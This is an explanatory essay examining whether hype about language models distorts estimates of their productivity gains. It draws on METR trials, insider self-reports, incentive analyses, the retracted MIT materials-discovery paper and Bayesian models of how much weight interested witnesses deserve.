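# Does hype about language models distort judgements of how productive they make people?

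## What is claimed for language models, and what counts as a productivity gain?

A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that writes, answers questions and produces computer code. The companies that build language models promise that the models raise productivity, the value of what people produce per hour of work. Economists, programmers and the companies' own staff disagree about how much they do. Much of the most detailed testimony comes from people who earn their living from the technology, so the dispute is also about how far to trust them. Critics call the favourable testimony hype, meaning public claims that are stronger than the evidence supports, whether or not the speaker believes them.

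Some of the highest reported productivity gains come from staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), they informally report an "uplift" of about twelve times from the company's internal models. Critics say such people have strong reasons to make these claims. The broadcaster KQED devoted a podcast episode to the "AI hype machine" and *The AI Con*, a book in which Emily Bender and Alex Hanna criticize both the boosters who promise utopia and the "doomers" who predict human extinction. The economist Servaas Storm (2025) argued that the investment boom rests on a belief in large productivity gains, and that evidence against that belief was growing.

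Measured results vary just as widely. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports that experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks with AI than without it in the first half of 2025. In a later METR experiment, published in November 2026, people with a newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with an older model achieved in eight hours. The results vary partly because the tools differ in age and partly because people call several different things a productivity gain.

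### The tools at the end of 2026

A language model returns text when asked a question. A coding agent runs such a model in a loop, in which it reads and edits files, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again, sometimes for hours. METR (2026) noted that by May 2026 agents could finish some software projects that would take a person days or weeks, though the evidence came from rebuilding existing software, which may not be typical of programming.

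OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in the company's research organisation. People still set the priorities there, and over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now finish 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models).

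Language models are weak at work that requires judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements and added more open-ended work, such as designing new tests for AI systems. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is probably because developers train models by rewarding success, which is easier when a computer can check the answer.

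Even so, these tools are far stronger than those in most published studies. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that agents in March 2025 could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance. The programmer Simon Willison called the models of November 2025 an inflection point that brought much harder coding problems within reach. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a human engineer five hours. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) recounts that Opus 4.5's successor, released two and a half months later, managed tasks of about twelve hours, though the 95% interval for that figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

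By November, that successor, Opus 4.6, was the weaker tool in the experiment with the 4.4 hours. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster, and the newer model gave a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment was a pilot, and because both groups had AI, it didn't directly compare working with AI to working without it. It does show how much a change of model within a single year can matter.

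So a result from 2023 or early 2025 is evidence about tools that few programmers would now choose. That is a reason to measure again, but it does not show that a new study would find a large gain. Studies take months and models change faster than that, so an enthusiast could use the age of the tools to dismiss every unwelcome result as soon as it is published.

### Five quantities under one name

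People who talk about AI and productivity may mean a benchmark score, a speed gain on one task, a gain in the value one worker produces, a firm's output, or a country's output per hour. A large gain in one of these can come with a small gain in the next.

A benchmark score is the result of a standard test. The best-known one in this debate is the time horizon, described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to do over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the humans needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do a professional's working day, because the tasks are self-contained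 and a computer can score them, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can grade. The timed humans also started each task without prior context, like a new hire. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

Performance on ordinary work can fall far short of such scores. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the institute's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead its benchmark index. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from the same index with OpenAI's records of its agents at work in-house. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's records. The exact ratio is not very reliable because it depends on converting one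 index into another, an objection Naam addresses. But a gap that large would be hard to explain by the conversion alone.

A speed gain is how much less time a given task takes with AI than without it. A value gain is how much more valuable a person's whole output is with AI. Suppose a worker has a ten-hour job worth 100 to the employer, and AI cuts it to five hours. The worker spends the other five hours using AI to build a polished dashboard that nobody asked for. The dashboard is worth 10 and would have taken twenty hours by hand. The worker is twice as fast on the original job and three times as fast overall, having done thirty hours' worth of work in ten. But the value of the output has risen only from 100 to 110, a gain of 10%. If the worker had instead done a second job of the same kind, that value would have doubled.

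METR calls extras of this sort "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them cheap, and sets out the general rule behind the example. Speed can refer to old tasks, the ones a person would do if AI did not exist, or to new tasks, the ones the person chooses once it does. Under some simplifying assumptions the value gain lies between the two:

gain on old tasks ≤ value gain ≤ gain on new tasks

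METR gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and making pull requests (proposed changes to a program), each of which takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The old day's work of four documents and four pull requests now takes six hours, a gain of 33%. If the engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, the new day yields four documents and eight pull requests, which would once have taken twelve hours, a gain of 50%. The gain in value depends on how well extra pull requests substitute for documents. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, the gain is 41%.

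The three figures are close together here, but they move further apart as AI gets better at some tasks and not at others. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the gains are 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. As the tools improve, speed figures therefore become a poorer guide to value.

The rule also assumes that people spend their time where it is worth most and know how much AI helps with each task. The worker with the dashboard does neither, so their value gain can be only 10%, smaller than their twofold gain on the old job. Both kinds of figure usually come from workers' own estimates. In METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026, the median estimate was 3x for speed but only 1.4x to 2x for value.

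Productivity gains are also hard to infer from how much workers produce. A July note by METR (2026) estimated the gain if Anthropic's researchers produced eight times as much code as before. If coding used to take half their time, and code and other work combine according to a Cobb-Douglas production function, the gain per researcher is 8 to the power of one half, or about 2.8 times. The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 times if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. These figures assume that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. They also leave out any help AI gives with other work, which would raise the estimates.

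A worker's gain may not raise a firm's output by as much, because output also depends on things AI has not sped up. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, with computing power as a further limit. In other companies, according to The Decoder, a trade publication, turning faster tasks into value depends on processes, incentives and the work of checking results, and many firms do not measure the productivity of office work at all. Cotra uses similar reasoning to reconcile the twelvefold gain self-reported at Anthropic with an estimate by her METR colleagues that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Researchers' labour is only one input to progress, and she very tentatively estimates that doubling the pace and sustaining it might take a tenfold gain in labour.

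A country's output per hour covers all firms and workers, including those who never use AI. Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic estimated in 2025 that use of the Claude chatbot implies an aggregate gain of roughly 17%. They found regular use in about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and a time saving of 80% on the tasks people brought to Claude, which makes those tasks five times faster. Multiplying 0.11 by the natural logarithm of 5 gives their result. METR thinks it is probably too high. A translator may finish the paragraphs she gives to Claude five times faster, but the rest of her job is unlikely to speed up as much. If people shift far enough towards the tasks AI does well, the observed tasks can become much faster while the value of their work barely rises.

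### How researchers measure a gain

Measuring AI's effect on productivity is hard because nobody can observe how the same week's work would have gone without it. A randomised trial provides a comparison by assigning AI to people or tasks at random. In METR's trials, programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and a random draw then marked each one as AI allowed or AI forbidden. This puts similar proportions of hard and easy tasks in both groups, so a difference in average time larger than chance would produce is the effect of AI. Chance still matters in small samples, and the 19% slowdown had a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

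Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for tasks that enter the trial. The result can still be distorted if the people or tasks studied differ from those left out, which is called a selection effect. METR ran into a severe one when it began repeating its trial in August 2025. More programmers now refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held some tasks back. One avoided entering jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some people. The missing people and tasks were probably those with the most to gain, so the trial probably understated the benefit. Records of chatbot use tend to overstate it, because people open the chatbot for jobs where they expect it to help.

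Self-reports, people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, are cheap to collect and can cover companies that would never host a trial. But respondents have the difficult task of imagining a month of work without AI and quantifying the difference. The question "how much faster are you?" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to old tasks or new ones. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

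### Who stands behind a study

A study is independent if its funders, data holders and authors do not gain from the result and cannot block its publication. Few studies fully meet these conditions, so independence is a matter of degree.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the twofold figure, is a mixed case. METR does not sell language models, but Anthropic held the data and had the right to redact anything not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help rival developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose where they rested on redacted material. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the access was unprecedented and included internal metrics and interviews with staff. Readers get an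 outside estimate, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, but cannot check much of the reasoning behind it.

METR's trials with programmers do better on these tests. METR paid the participants itself and published the data. Yet it calls the results of the second trial an unreliable signal because of the missing people and tasks. OpenAI fails all four tests when it reports on its own agents, but it still published the 75% failure rate. Independence removes one source of error, but others remain.

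The claim that insiders are biased is separate from the claim that the tools are less useful than insiders say, but critics often treat proof of the first as proof of the second. Someone who profits from a statement may make it whether or not it is true, so the statement is weaker evidence (its likelihood ratio, how much more likely the person is to make the statement if it is true than if it is false, is closer to one). That is a reason to look for other evidence, not to believe the opposite. The tools can also be less useful than insiders say when nobody is biased. A researcher who adds up the hours that this month's tasks would have taken by hand may honestly report a twelvefold gain, even though the value of the month's work has grown far less.

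## What do AI researchers gain by promoting the technology?

The argument from incentives has four steps. People who work on AI gain when others believe that language models are useful. People tend to say what benefits them, and often come to believe it. Most of what the public hears about AI comes from those who work on it, even when journalists report it. The public therefore gets too favourable a picture of the technology.

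Hardly anyone disputes the first step. The second is true of only some people, and the third has weakened as more people have tried the tools. Even if every step held, the argument would establish only the direction of the error, so a reported twofold gain could really be 1.9-fold or 1.1-fold.

### Who gains, and what they gain

Employees of AI companies have the most money at stake. Many own shares in their employer, and the value of those shares depends on how much investors expect customers to pay. Business customers pay largely because they hope to save labour, so employees get richer when others believe in productivity gains. Employers also have some control over what their researchers publish. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) cites leaked documents in which Google directed its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. A company with its own economic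 research team, such as OpenAI, can also choose which effects the team studies.

Some academics depend on technology companies for grants, and often for access to the systems they study. Abdalla and Abdalla looked for company funding among 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They found that 77 had received grants or awards from large technology companies and 72 had not, but they could not tell for the other 118. The paper's headline figure of 52% is the share among the 149 whose funding was known. If none of the other 118 took company money, the share would be 29%. Including student funding and past jobs raises the share to 84% of those with known histories, or at least 47% of all 267.

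These figures predate ChatGPT, and they measure how many academics are exposed to company influence, not how many give in to it. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove any intention to influence academics. They draw a comparison with the tobacco industry, which funded much sound research, most of it on subjects other than the harm done by smoking. Funders can influence a field by choosing which questions it studies, without tampering with the results. In research on productivity, the equivalent would be many honest studies of the tasks that AI does best.

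Academics without company funding still need publications, citations and grants, which are easier to get in a field that everyone thinks important. They also have to get noticed among many other papers. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025) reports that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, received over 10,000 papers for its 2025 meeting and nearly 20,000 for the next. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) describes a "novelty trap" in which funders with plenty of money and little patience reward researchers who exaggerate how fast and inventive their work is and play down its problems. These academics can also build careers by debunking hype, so they have incentives on both sides.

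Safety researchers study how AI might cause serious harm. Their grants and standing depend on AI being powerful now or soon, whether or not anyone makes money from it. Bareis (2026) therefore counts warnings of catastrophe as hype, along with promises of abundance, in *Ask Me Anything*, a study of how ChatGPT was promoted. In 2023 prominent figures signed open letters that called for a six-month pause in AI development and warned of human extinction. Bareis argues that the letters drew attention to chatbots and away from present problems such as misinformation, while the companies kept developing AI.

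Safety researchers' results do not always favour their interests. METR's work matters more if AI is powerful, yet METR published a finding that AI slowed programmers down by 19%. Company staff can also have mixed interests. If a company's safety rules impose duties once AI speeds up research by a set amount, a low estimate of the speedup is more convenient.

### Four routes from interest to error

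Researchers' interest in promoting language models can lead to a false picture of them through lying, selective reporting, sincere but motivated belief, or self-selection. Outsiders can easily confuse these, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

Liars know that their claims are false, so the sign of a lie is a public claim that conflicts with the private record. Thais recalls that the Chinese technology company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, to advertise a better score. The remedy is to give outsiders access to the raw data and to punish those who fake it. Once someone has lied about one result, there is little reason to rely on their other results until somebody checks them.

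Selective reporting can mislead readers even when every sentence is true. Suppose a company tries its coding agent with ten customers. Four finish their work 30% faster and the other six see no change, for an average gain of 12%. If the company writes up only the four, readers see a gain of 30%. They need the other six results to correct that figure, however honest the company is. Signs of selection include a shortage of disappointing findings, and small studies that report bigger effects than large ones, since small studies with disappointing results are the easiest to leave unpublished. Researchers can guard against selective reporting by registering their studies in advance and publishing every result.

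Motivated belief is harder to catch. The speaker's private messages match the public statements, and the speaker uses the product and keeps the shares, so an audit would find nothing wrong. The error appears only when someone compares many such estimates with measurements and finds that most of them miss in the same direction. The remedy is then to measure instead of asking, or to adjust each new estimate by the usual past error. Abdalla and Abdalla are describing motivated belief when they say that money can influence researchers who fully intend to be fair.

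People who already find AI impressive choose to work on it, and people who find it dull or useless do something else. This self-selection happens before anyone is paid, so taking researchers' salaries away would not change their opinions. Evidence of what people thought before they joined, and of what those who left or turned down a job think now, would help separate self-selection from the influence of pay. Self-selection also makes agreement within the field weaker evidence than it looks, since people who joined because the technology impressed them have not reached independent verdicts on it. They may still be right, and some probably joined because they saw earlier than others what the tools could do.

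Bareis places promoters of chatbots between liars and sincere believers, and calls their talk "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's word for talk by people who do not care whether what they say is true. That may fit some promoters, but Bareis infers their state of mind from published texts, which would read much the same if the writers believed every word. A better test would be to check whether the same person makes different claims to investors, regulators and engineers.

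### What pushes the other way

Researchers who exaggerate also lose standing with colleagues when their results fail to hold up, and rival laboratories have a strong incentive to look for such failures. Outsiders can expose companies' failures too. Thais cites Gender Shades, a study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found gender and racial bias in commercial facial recognition software, which pushed the companies to improve it.

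Customers are also a check on hype, because they can try the product. A programmer can find out in an afternoon whether a coding agent fixes a particular bug, but finding out whether it makes a team more productive is much harder. Competition for customers should therefore restrain claims about what a tool can do more than claims about its value to employers, which matter more to this report's question.

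The law punishes some false statements to investors. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over exaggerated claims about their use of AI. Delphia had said that its investment process used AI to learn from its clients' data, which the regulator said was false. The two firms agreed to pay a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings. An investigator could check their claims because they concerned present facts. A chief executive who predicts that AI will double the productivity of office workers runs much less legal risk, because a wrong forecast is not necessarily fraudulent.

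### Bold claims in papers and the press

If the incentives matter, they should show in what researchers publish. But strong language may reflect either exaggeration or strong results. Qiu and two co-authors tried to distinguish the two in a project based largely at the University of Michigan. MIDAS's *Measuring AI Hype — With AI*, an account of the project from one of the university's institutes, describes two failed attempts. Qiu first asked a language model to rate how far each abstract (the summary at the head of a paper) overstated its findings, and nearly all scored two or three out of ten. She then asked for versions ranging gradually from cautious to promotional, but the model could produce only the extremes.

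The third method worked. A language model reduces a paper to its methods, experiments and results. From that material it writes thirty new abstracts, each in the voice of a different character, such as a sleep-deprived doctoral student or a famous AI researcher. A model acting as judge then compares the real abstract with each of the thirty and picks the one that makes the stronger claims. Each text gets a strength π, chosen to fit these verdicts under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking competitors from pairwise contests:

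probability that A is judged bolder than B = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))

An abstract's score is the logarithm of its strength, so an abstract that scores one unit higher than another should win about 73% of the time. In a check with 42 computer science graduates, the majority agreed with the judge in 88% of comparisons.

Qiu and colleagues scored the boldness of the abstracts of 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2025. Among papers with the same review scores, subfield and year, each extra unit of boldness was associated with about 24 more citations and three more mentions in news outlets and blogs. One extra point from the reviewers was associated with about 89 more citations. Reviewers did not give higher scores to papers with bolder abstracts, probably because they read the whole paper, while many other readers stop at the abstract.

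This is good evidence that bold writing is rewarded, although bold papers may also differ in ways that review scores don't capture, such as having a more fashionable topic. It is weaker evidence of overclaiming, because the method measures how strongly an abstract is worded compared with others that could describe the same results, and strong wording is sometimes justified. The method also could not detect an experiment that researchers ran but left out of the paper.

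Boldness rose sharply after 2023, which Qiu and colleagues attribute largely to authors using language models to write. They estimate that models wrote 21% of the text in the boldest tenth of recent abstracts and 9% in the most cautious tenth. Two-thirds of the thirty characters also wrote more boldly than the human authors had. Some of the recent hype in AI papers may therefore come from how language models write rather than from greater ambition, though ambitious authors may also use the models most. OpenAI gave the project free use of its models, but the result was still unflattering.

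Strong claims with thin support are another sign of overclaiming. *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (de Wynter, 2024) examined over 2,000 works that cited the papers on OpenAI's GPT-3 or GPT-4. In 57% of the articles on language models, the authors claimed to have beaten the best previous results. Only a quarter of those articles included statistical tests, a lower share than among articles with no such claim, and 39% had no section on limitations. A language model classified the articles, with about 92% accuracy on the samples de Wynter checked by hand.

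Other details in the study fit the incentive explanation less well. De Wynter found no detectable difference in citations between papers that reported negative results and papers that did not, so hiding failures may benefit researchers less than critics suppose. Researchers were also publishing very quickly, which could explain much of the missing statistics. And de Wynter works at Microsoft, which sells language models, so at least one employee with a stake in the technology was free to publish criticism of the field.

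Newspapers and companies amplify each other, according to Bareis, who read the websites of six chatbots, statements by prominent technology figures and 86 *New York Times* articles, all from November 2022 to August 2024. OpenAI invited users to "Ask me anything" at a time when ChatGPT could not look anything up and often made up its answers. Bill Gates announced that the age of AI had begun. But the image of a battle between technology giants came more from the newspaper than from the companies. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the newspaper that he worried when people talked about a race.

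Bareis identified themes by close reading and did not count the sober articles for comparison with the excited ones. The study therefore shows how the promotion worked, but not how much of the coverage was exaggerated. It also covers early chatbots, and some claims that sounded like hype in 2023 have held up better than that year's products.

### The paper MIT disowned

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a second-year doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large randomised trial with skilled workers in a real company, which productivity researchers badly wanted. An unnamed American firm had supposedly given 1,018 scientists, in random order, a specialised AI tool (not a chatbot) for discovering materials. With the tool, they reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents,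 and the output of the best scientists nearly doubled.

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate whose estimates of AI's economic benefits are modest, called the paper "fantastic". His MIT colleague David Autor said he was "floored". *The Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered it. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service also referred to it.

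Futurism, drawing on *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that in January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science asked Autor and Acemoglu how the tool worked, and how a laboratory he had never heard of had achieved such gains. They could not find out and took their concerns to MIT. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), published that May, MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

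MIT cited student privacy and did not say what had gone wrong. In *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, the materials scientist Ben Shindel argues that the student probably invented the data. He points out that few companies have a thousand people discovering materials, and that it would be strange for one of them to run such a trial and give the results to a first-year student. Every result was also suspiciously clean. Yet Shindel had not opened the paper when it first appeared, because its finding that scientists became more productive sounded unsurprising.

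The student had the usual academic incentives to build a career and a reputation. Acemoglu and Autor had no obvious financial reason to praise the paper, and Acemoglu's own work pointed to the opposite conclusion. They seem to have believed it because it was impressive and plausible. False evidence can spread this way among people who have no financial stake in it, and a reader who checks only for conflicts of interest will miss it. The two economists also prompted the review that discredited the paper.

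A second favourable result spread just as easily. In May 2025 a journal in the Nature group published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 51 studies and found that ChatGPT improves students' learning. Readers opened it almost 400,000 times within a month, according to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026). The journal later retracted it over discrepancies in the analysis. Ben Williamson, an education researcher at Edinburgh, had been suspicious because the studies came from the first two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, when few good ones could have been finished.

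### Experts and the public

One way to look for bias is to compare people in the field with everyone else. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, in the second half of 2024. Pew found the experts among the authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences. Of the experts, 73% expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next twenty years, compared with 23% of the public. And 76% of the experts expected to benefit personally from AI, compared with 24% of the public.

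The fifty-point gap may not be due to bias alone, because the experts differ from the public in what they know as well as in what they stand to gain. Pew Research Center found that 98% of the experts had used a chatbot, compared with only a third of the public. Experts may have talked themselves into optimism, or most of the public may have been judging tools they had never tried. The gap could also reflect who chose to enter the field, or who answered the survey. Its size alone cannot show how much each of these contributes.

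Even among people who had used a chatbot, 61% of experts called it very or extremely helpful, compared with 33% of the public. Limiting the comparison to users makes it slightly fairer, but experts probably use chatbots more skilfully, and many write code, which is one of the things language models do best.

A better test would compare people with similar knowledge of AI but different interests in promoting it. In the survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. Incentives could explain this gap, but it would also appear if people who trust companies are more willing to work for them, or if employees see good practices that outsiders do not. The question was also about responsibility rather than usefulness.

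Other answers are hard to explain by self-interest alone. Among the experts, 63% of men but 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, even though both groups had careers in the field. The experts were also about as likely as the public to worry that AI would give people false information (70% and 66%).

The questions also don't separate whether AI works from whether it will be good for people. In 2024, 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, compared with 39% of the experts. By June 2026, the public's figure had reached 71% (Pew Research Center, 2026). Someone who expects AI to replace workers presumably thinks it can do at least some of their work, so the public's pessimism doesn't necessarily mean it doubts the technology. Isolating the effect of a stake in AI would require asking the same researchers directly about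 its usefulness before and after they move from universities into companies.

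## How much weight does an interested witness deserve?

An AI researcher could object that the argument from incentives is an ad hominem, a fallacy that attacks the speaker instead of the claim. The objection has some force, because if a coding agent halves the time a job takes, it does so whether or not the person who reports it owns shares in the developer.

Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who studied everyday argument, was more lenient towards attacks on a speaker's bias in his 1998 book *Ad Hominem Arguments*. Lawyers have good reason to question witnesses about their interests, since a biased person is less likely to have weighed the evidence on both sides. Listeners who have only that person's word should therefore give it less credit. The attack becomes a fallacy when critics treat bias as proof that the claim is false, or use it to avoid an argument they could check.

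Suppose an employee who owns shares in an AI company says that its model has made her three times as productive. Readers have to take her word for it, so her shares are relevant. If she also publishes a program she wrote with the model, anyone can run it, and her shares don't affect whether it works. They may still have influenced which program she chose to publish, so checkable evidence like this can show what the model did once, but not how often it does it.

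### What praise is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much less an interested witness's praise should count. The odds that a claim is true after new evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. For example, a listener might start out thinking a tool is as likely to give a large gain as not, which is odds of 1 to 1. If a neutral witness would praise the tool with probability 0.8 when the gain is large and 0.2 when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so praise raises the odds to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. If an interested witness would praise it with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.70 in the same two cases, the ratio is about 1.36, and praise raises the probability to about 58%.

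| Witness | Praises if gain is large | Praises if it is not | Belief after praise | Belief after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 20% |
| Interested | 0.95 | 0.70 | 58% | 14% |

Praise from an interested witness is weak evidence, but it still counts in the tool's favour. It would count against the tool only if the listener believed that interested witnesses praise bad tools more often than good ones. Criticism from the interested witness lowers the listener's belief in the tool more than criticism from the neutral one does. The listener expected the interested witness to praise the tool with a probability of 82.5%, so praise changes that belief little, while criticism is a surprise.

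These probabilities are invented, and the result depends mostly on one of them, the chance that the interested witness praises a tool that brings no large gain. If that chance were 0.40 instead of 0.70, praise would raise belief to 70%. If it were 0.95, praise would not change belief. Nobody has measured this chance for AI researchers, but there is some related evidence from medicine. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophical paper on how laypeople can choose between rival authorities, cites a comparison of published research on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors and 5% of studies with drug company sponsors. The gap probably overstates the bias, since companies may mainly fund studies of drugs they expect to do well.

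### Ten voices and one bias

If ten insiders made the same claim independently, a listener could raise 1.36 to the tenth power and end up about 95% sure. But Goldman shows that a second believer adds nothing if they are just as likely to follow the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right. This is true of a guru's disciples and of people who pass on a rumour.

A shared bias can even make ten voices worth less than one. Suppose there is a 60% chance that pressure in the industry makes every insider praise the tool, whatever its merits. Otherwise they all speak freely, and each praises it with probability 0.875 if the gain is large and 0.25 if it is not. Taken singly, each is the same interested witness as before:

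0.60 + 0.40 × 0.875 = 0.95

0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70

The first insider's praise raises belief that the tool is good to 58%, and the second's raises it to 59%. If all ten praise the tool, belief falls back to 54%. Ten people speaking freely would all praise even a good tool only about a quarter of the time, so unanimity is mainly a sign of pressure. A single critic among the ten would rule out pressure and make the other nine's praise nearly conclusive. Pressure in real industries is not all-or-nothing, so the effect is milder in practice, but praise from a field is still worth more when some of its members openly criticise the product.

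Agreement also counts for more when people reach it independently. Goldman's examples are scientists who run different experiments, and a colleague who looks for flaws in the first person's reasons before agreeing. Two engineers who watched the same demonstration at the same company have neither run separate tests nor checked each other's reasons.

### Free talk and silence

In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of what a listener can learn from someone who wants to be believed, when the speaker can make statements freely and nobody can check them. Suppose a tool's productivity gain could be anything from 0% to 100%, with every value equally likely. The seller knows the true figure and wants the buyer's estimate to be ten points too high. If the buyer believed exact figures, the seller would add ten points. A buyer who expected this would subtract ten, the seller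 would then add twenty, and the buyer would soon learn nothing from exact figures.

Vague statements can still be credible. In this example, the seller can credibly say only whether the gain is under or over 30%. A seller whose tool gives a 25% gain would like the buyer to believe 35%. Saying "over 30%" would lead the buyer to guess 65%, the middle of that range, while saying "under 30%" would lead to a guess of 15%. Since 15% is closer to 35%, the seller tells the truth. If the seller wanted to exaggerate by only one point, up to seven different ranges could be credible. If the seller wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the buyer should ignore whatever the seller says.

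By this reasoning, a careful listener learns very little from a precise multiple given by someone who wants investors to believe the highest possible number. But the buyers in the model know exactly how biased the seller is and correct for it, so we can't use the model to judge how far ordinary listeners are misled. The model also leaves out the colleagues and customers who may later catch an exaggeration.

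In a 1981 paper, Paul Milgrom considered sellers who can hide evidence but cannot fake it. Suppose a company has run a trial of its tool, and buyers think gains of 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% are equally likely. If buyers assume that a silent company found the average gain, 20%, then a company that found 30% or 40% will publish. Silence then implies one of the three lower results, which average 10%, so a company that found 20% will publish too. By the same reasoning, so will a company that found 10%. Only a company that found no gain stays silent, so buyers can take silence to mean 0%.

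The argument requires buyers to know that the evidence exists. If they think it equally likely that the company never ran a trial, silence lowers their estimate only from 20% to about 16%. The argument also requires that publishing has no downside for the company. AI companies certainly hold records of how their staff use agents, so outsiders know there is something to publish. But the companies can say, as Anthropic did when it removed evidence from METR's assessment, that publication would help their rivals. That may be true, so their silence is harder to interpret.

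Company policy can have the same effect. Nicholas Carlini (2025), in *Career Update*, writes that getting papers approved became considerably harder during his seven years as a security researcher at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. He blamed the laboratory's leadership and left for Anthropic. His complaint was about research on security and privacy, not productivity. But if a company makes all publication difficult, a missing paper is weaker evidence of what the researchers found.

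### Choosing between experts

Laypeople who hear two experts disagree usually cannot settle the question themselves. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence they can use: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, credentials and appraisals from people who know the field, signs that an expert has a stake in the answer or is biased, and each expert's track record.

Goldman doubts that laypeople can judge most expert arguments directly, because the premises are too technical. They may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other does not, but a practised debater can create that impression without knowing more. *Experts* focuses on assessing the people who testify, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later criticism, contrasts this with assessing the issue for oneself. Assessing the issue is usually hopeless for a novice. Language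 models are a partial exception, because customers can try them, but this helps little in judging productivity.

Counting how many people hold a view works badly because people in one industry share employers, sources and incentives. Credentials are not much better, because they often certify the wrong skill. Someone who trains language models well has no special training in measuring work, and many labour economists have never used a coding agent. Even the right credentials offer limited protection. The two MIT economists who praised the discredited paper on materials discovery were eminent in the relevant field.

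An expert's interests are among the easiest things for a layperson to discover. Goldman's rule is that a layperson with nothing else to go on should trust an unbiased expert over a clearly biased one. This rule seldom settles a dispute about AI, since some critics also have books to sell and positions to defend. Goldman worries more about biases that affect a whole discipline. Researchers who compete for funds may habitually overstate their findings to outsiders, and a layperson who asks for a second opinion will then hear the same overstatement.

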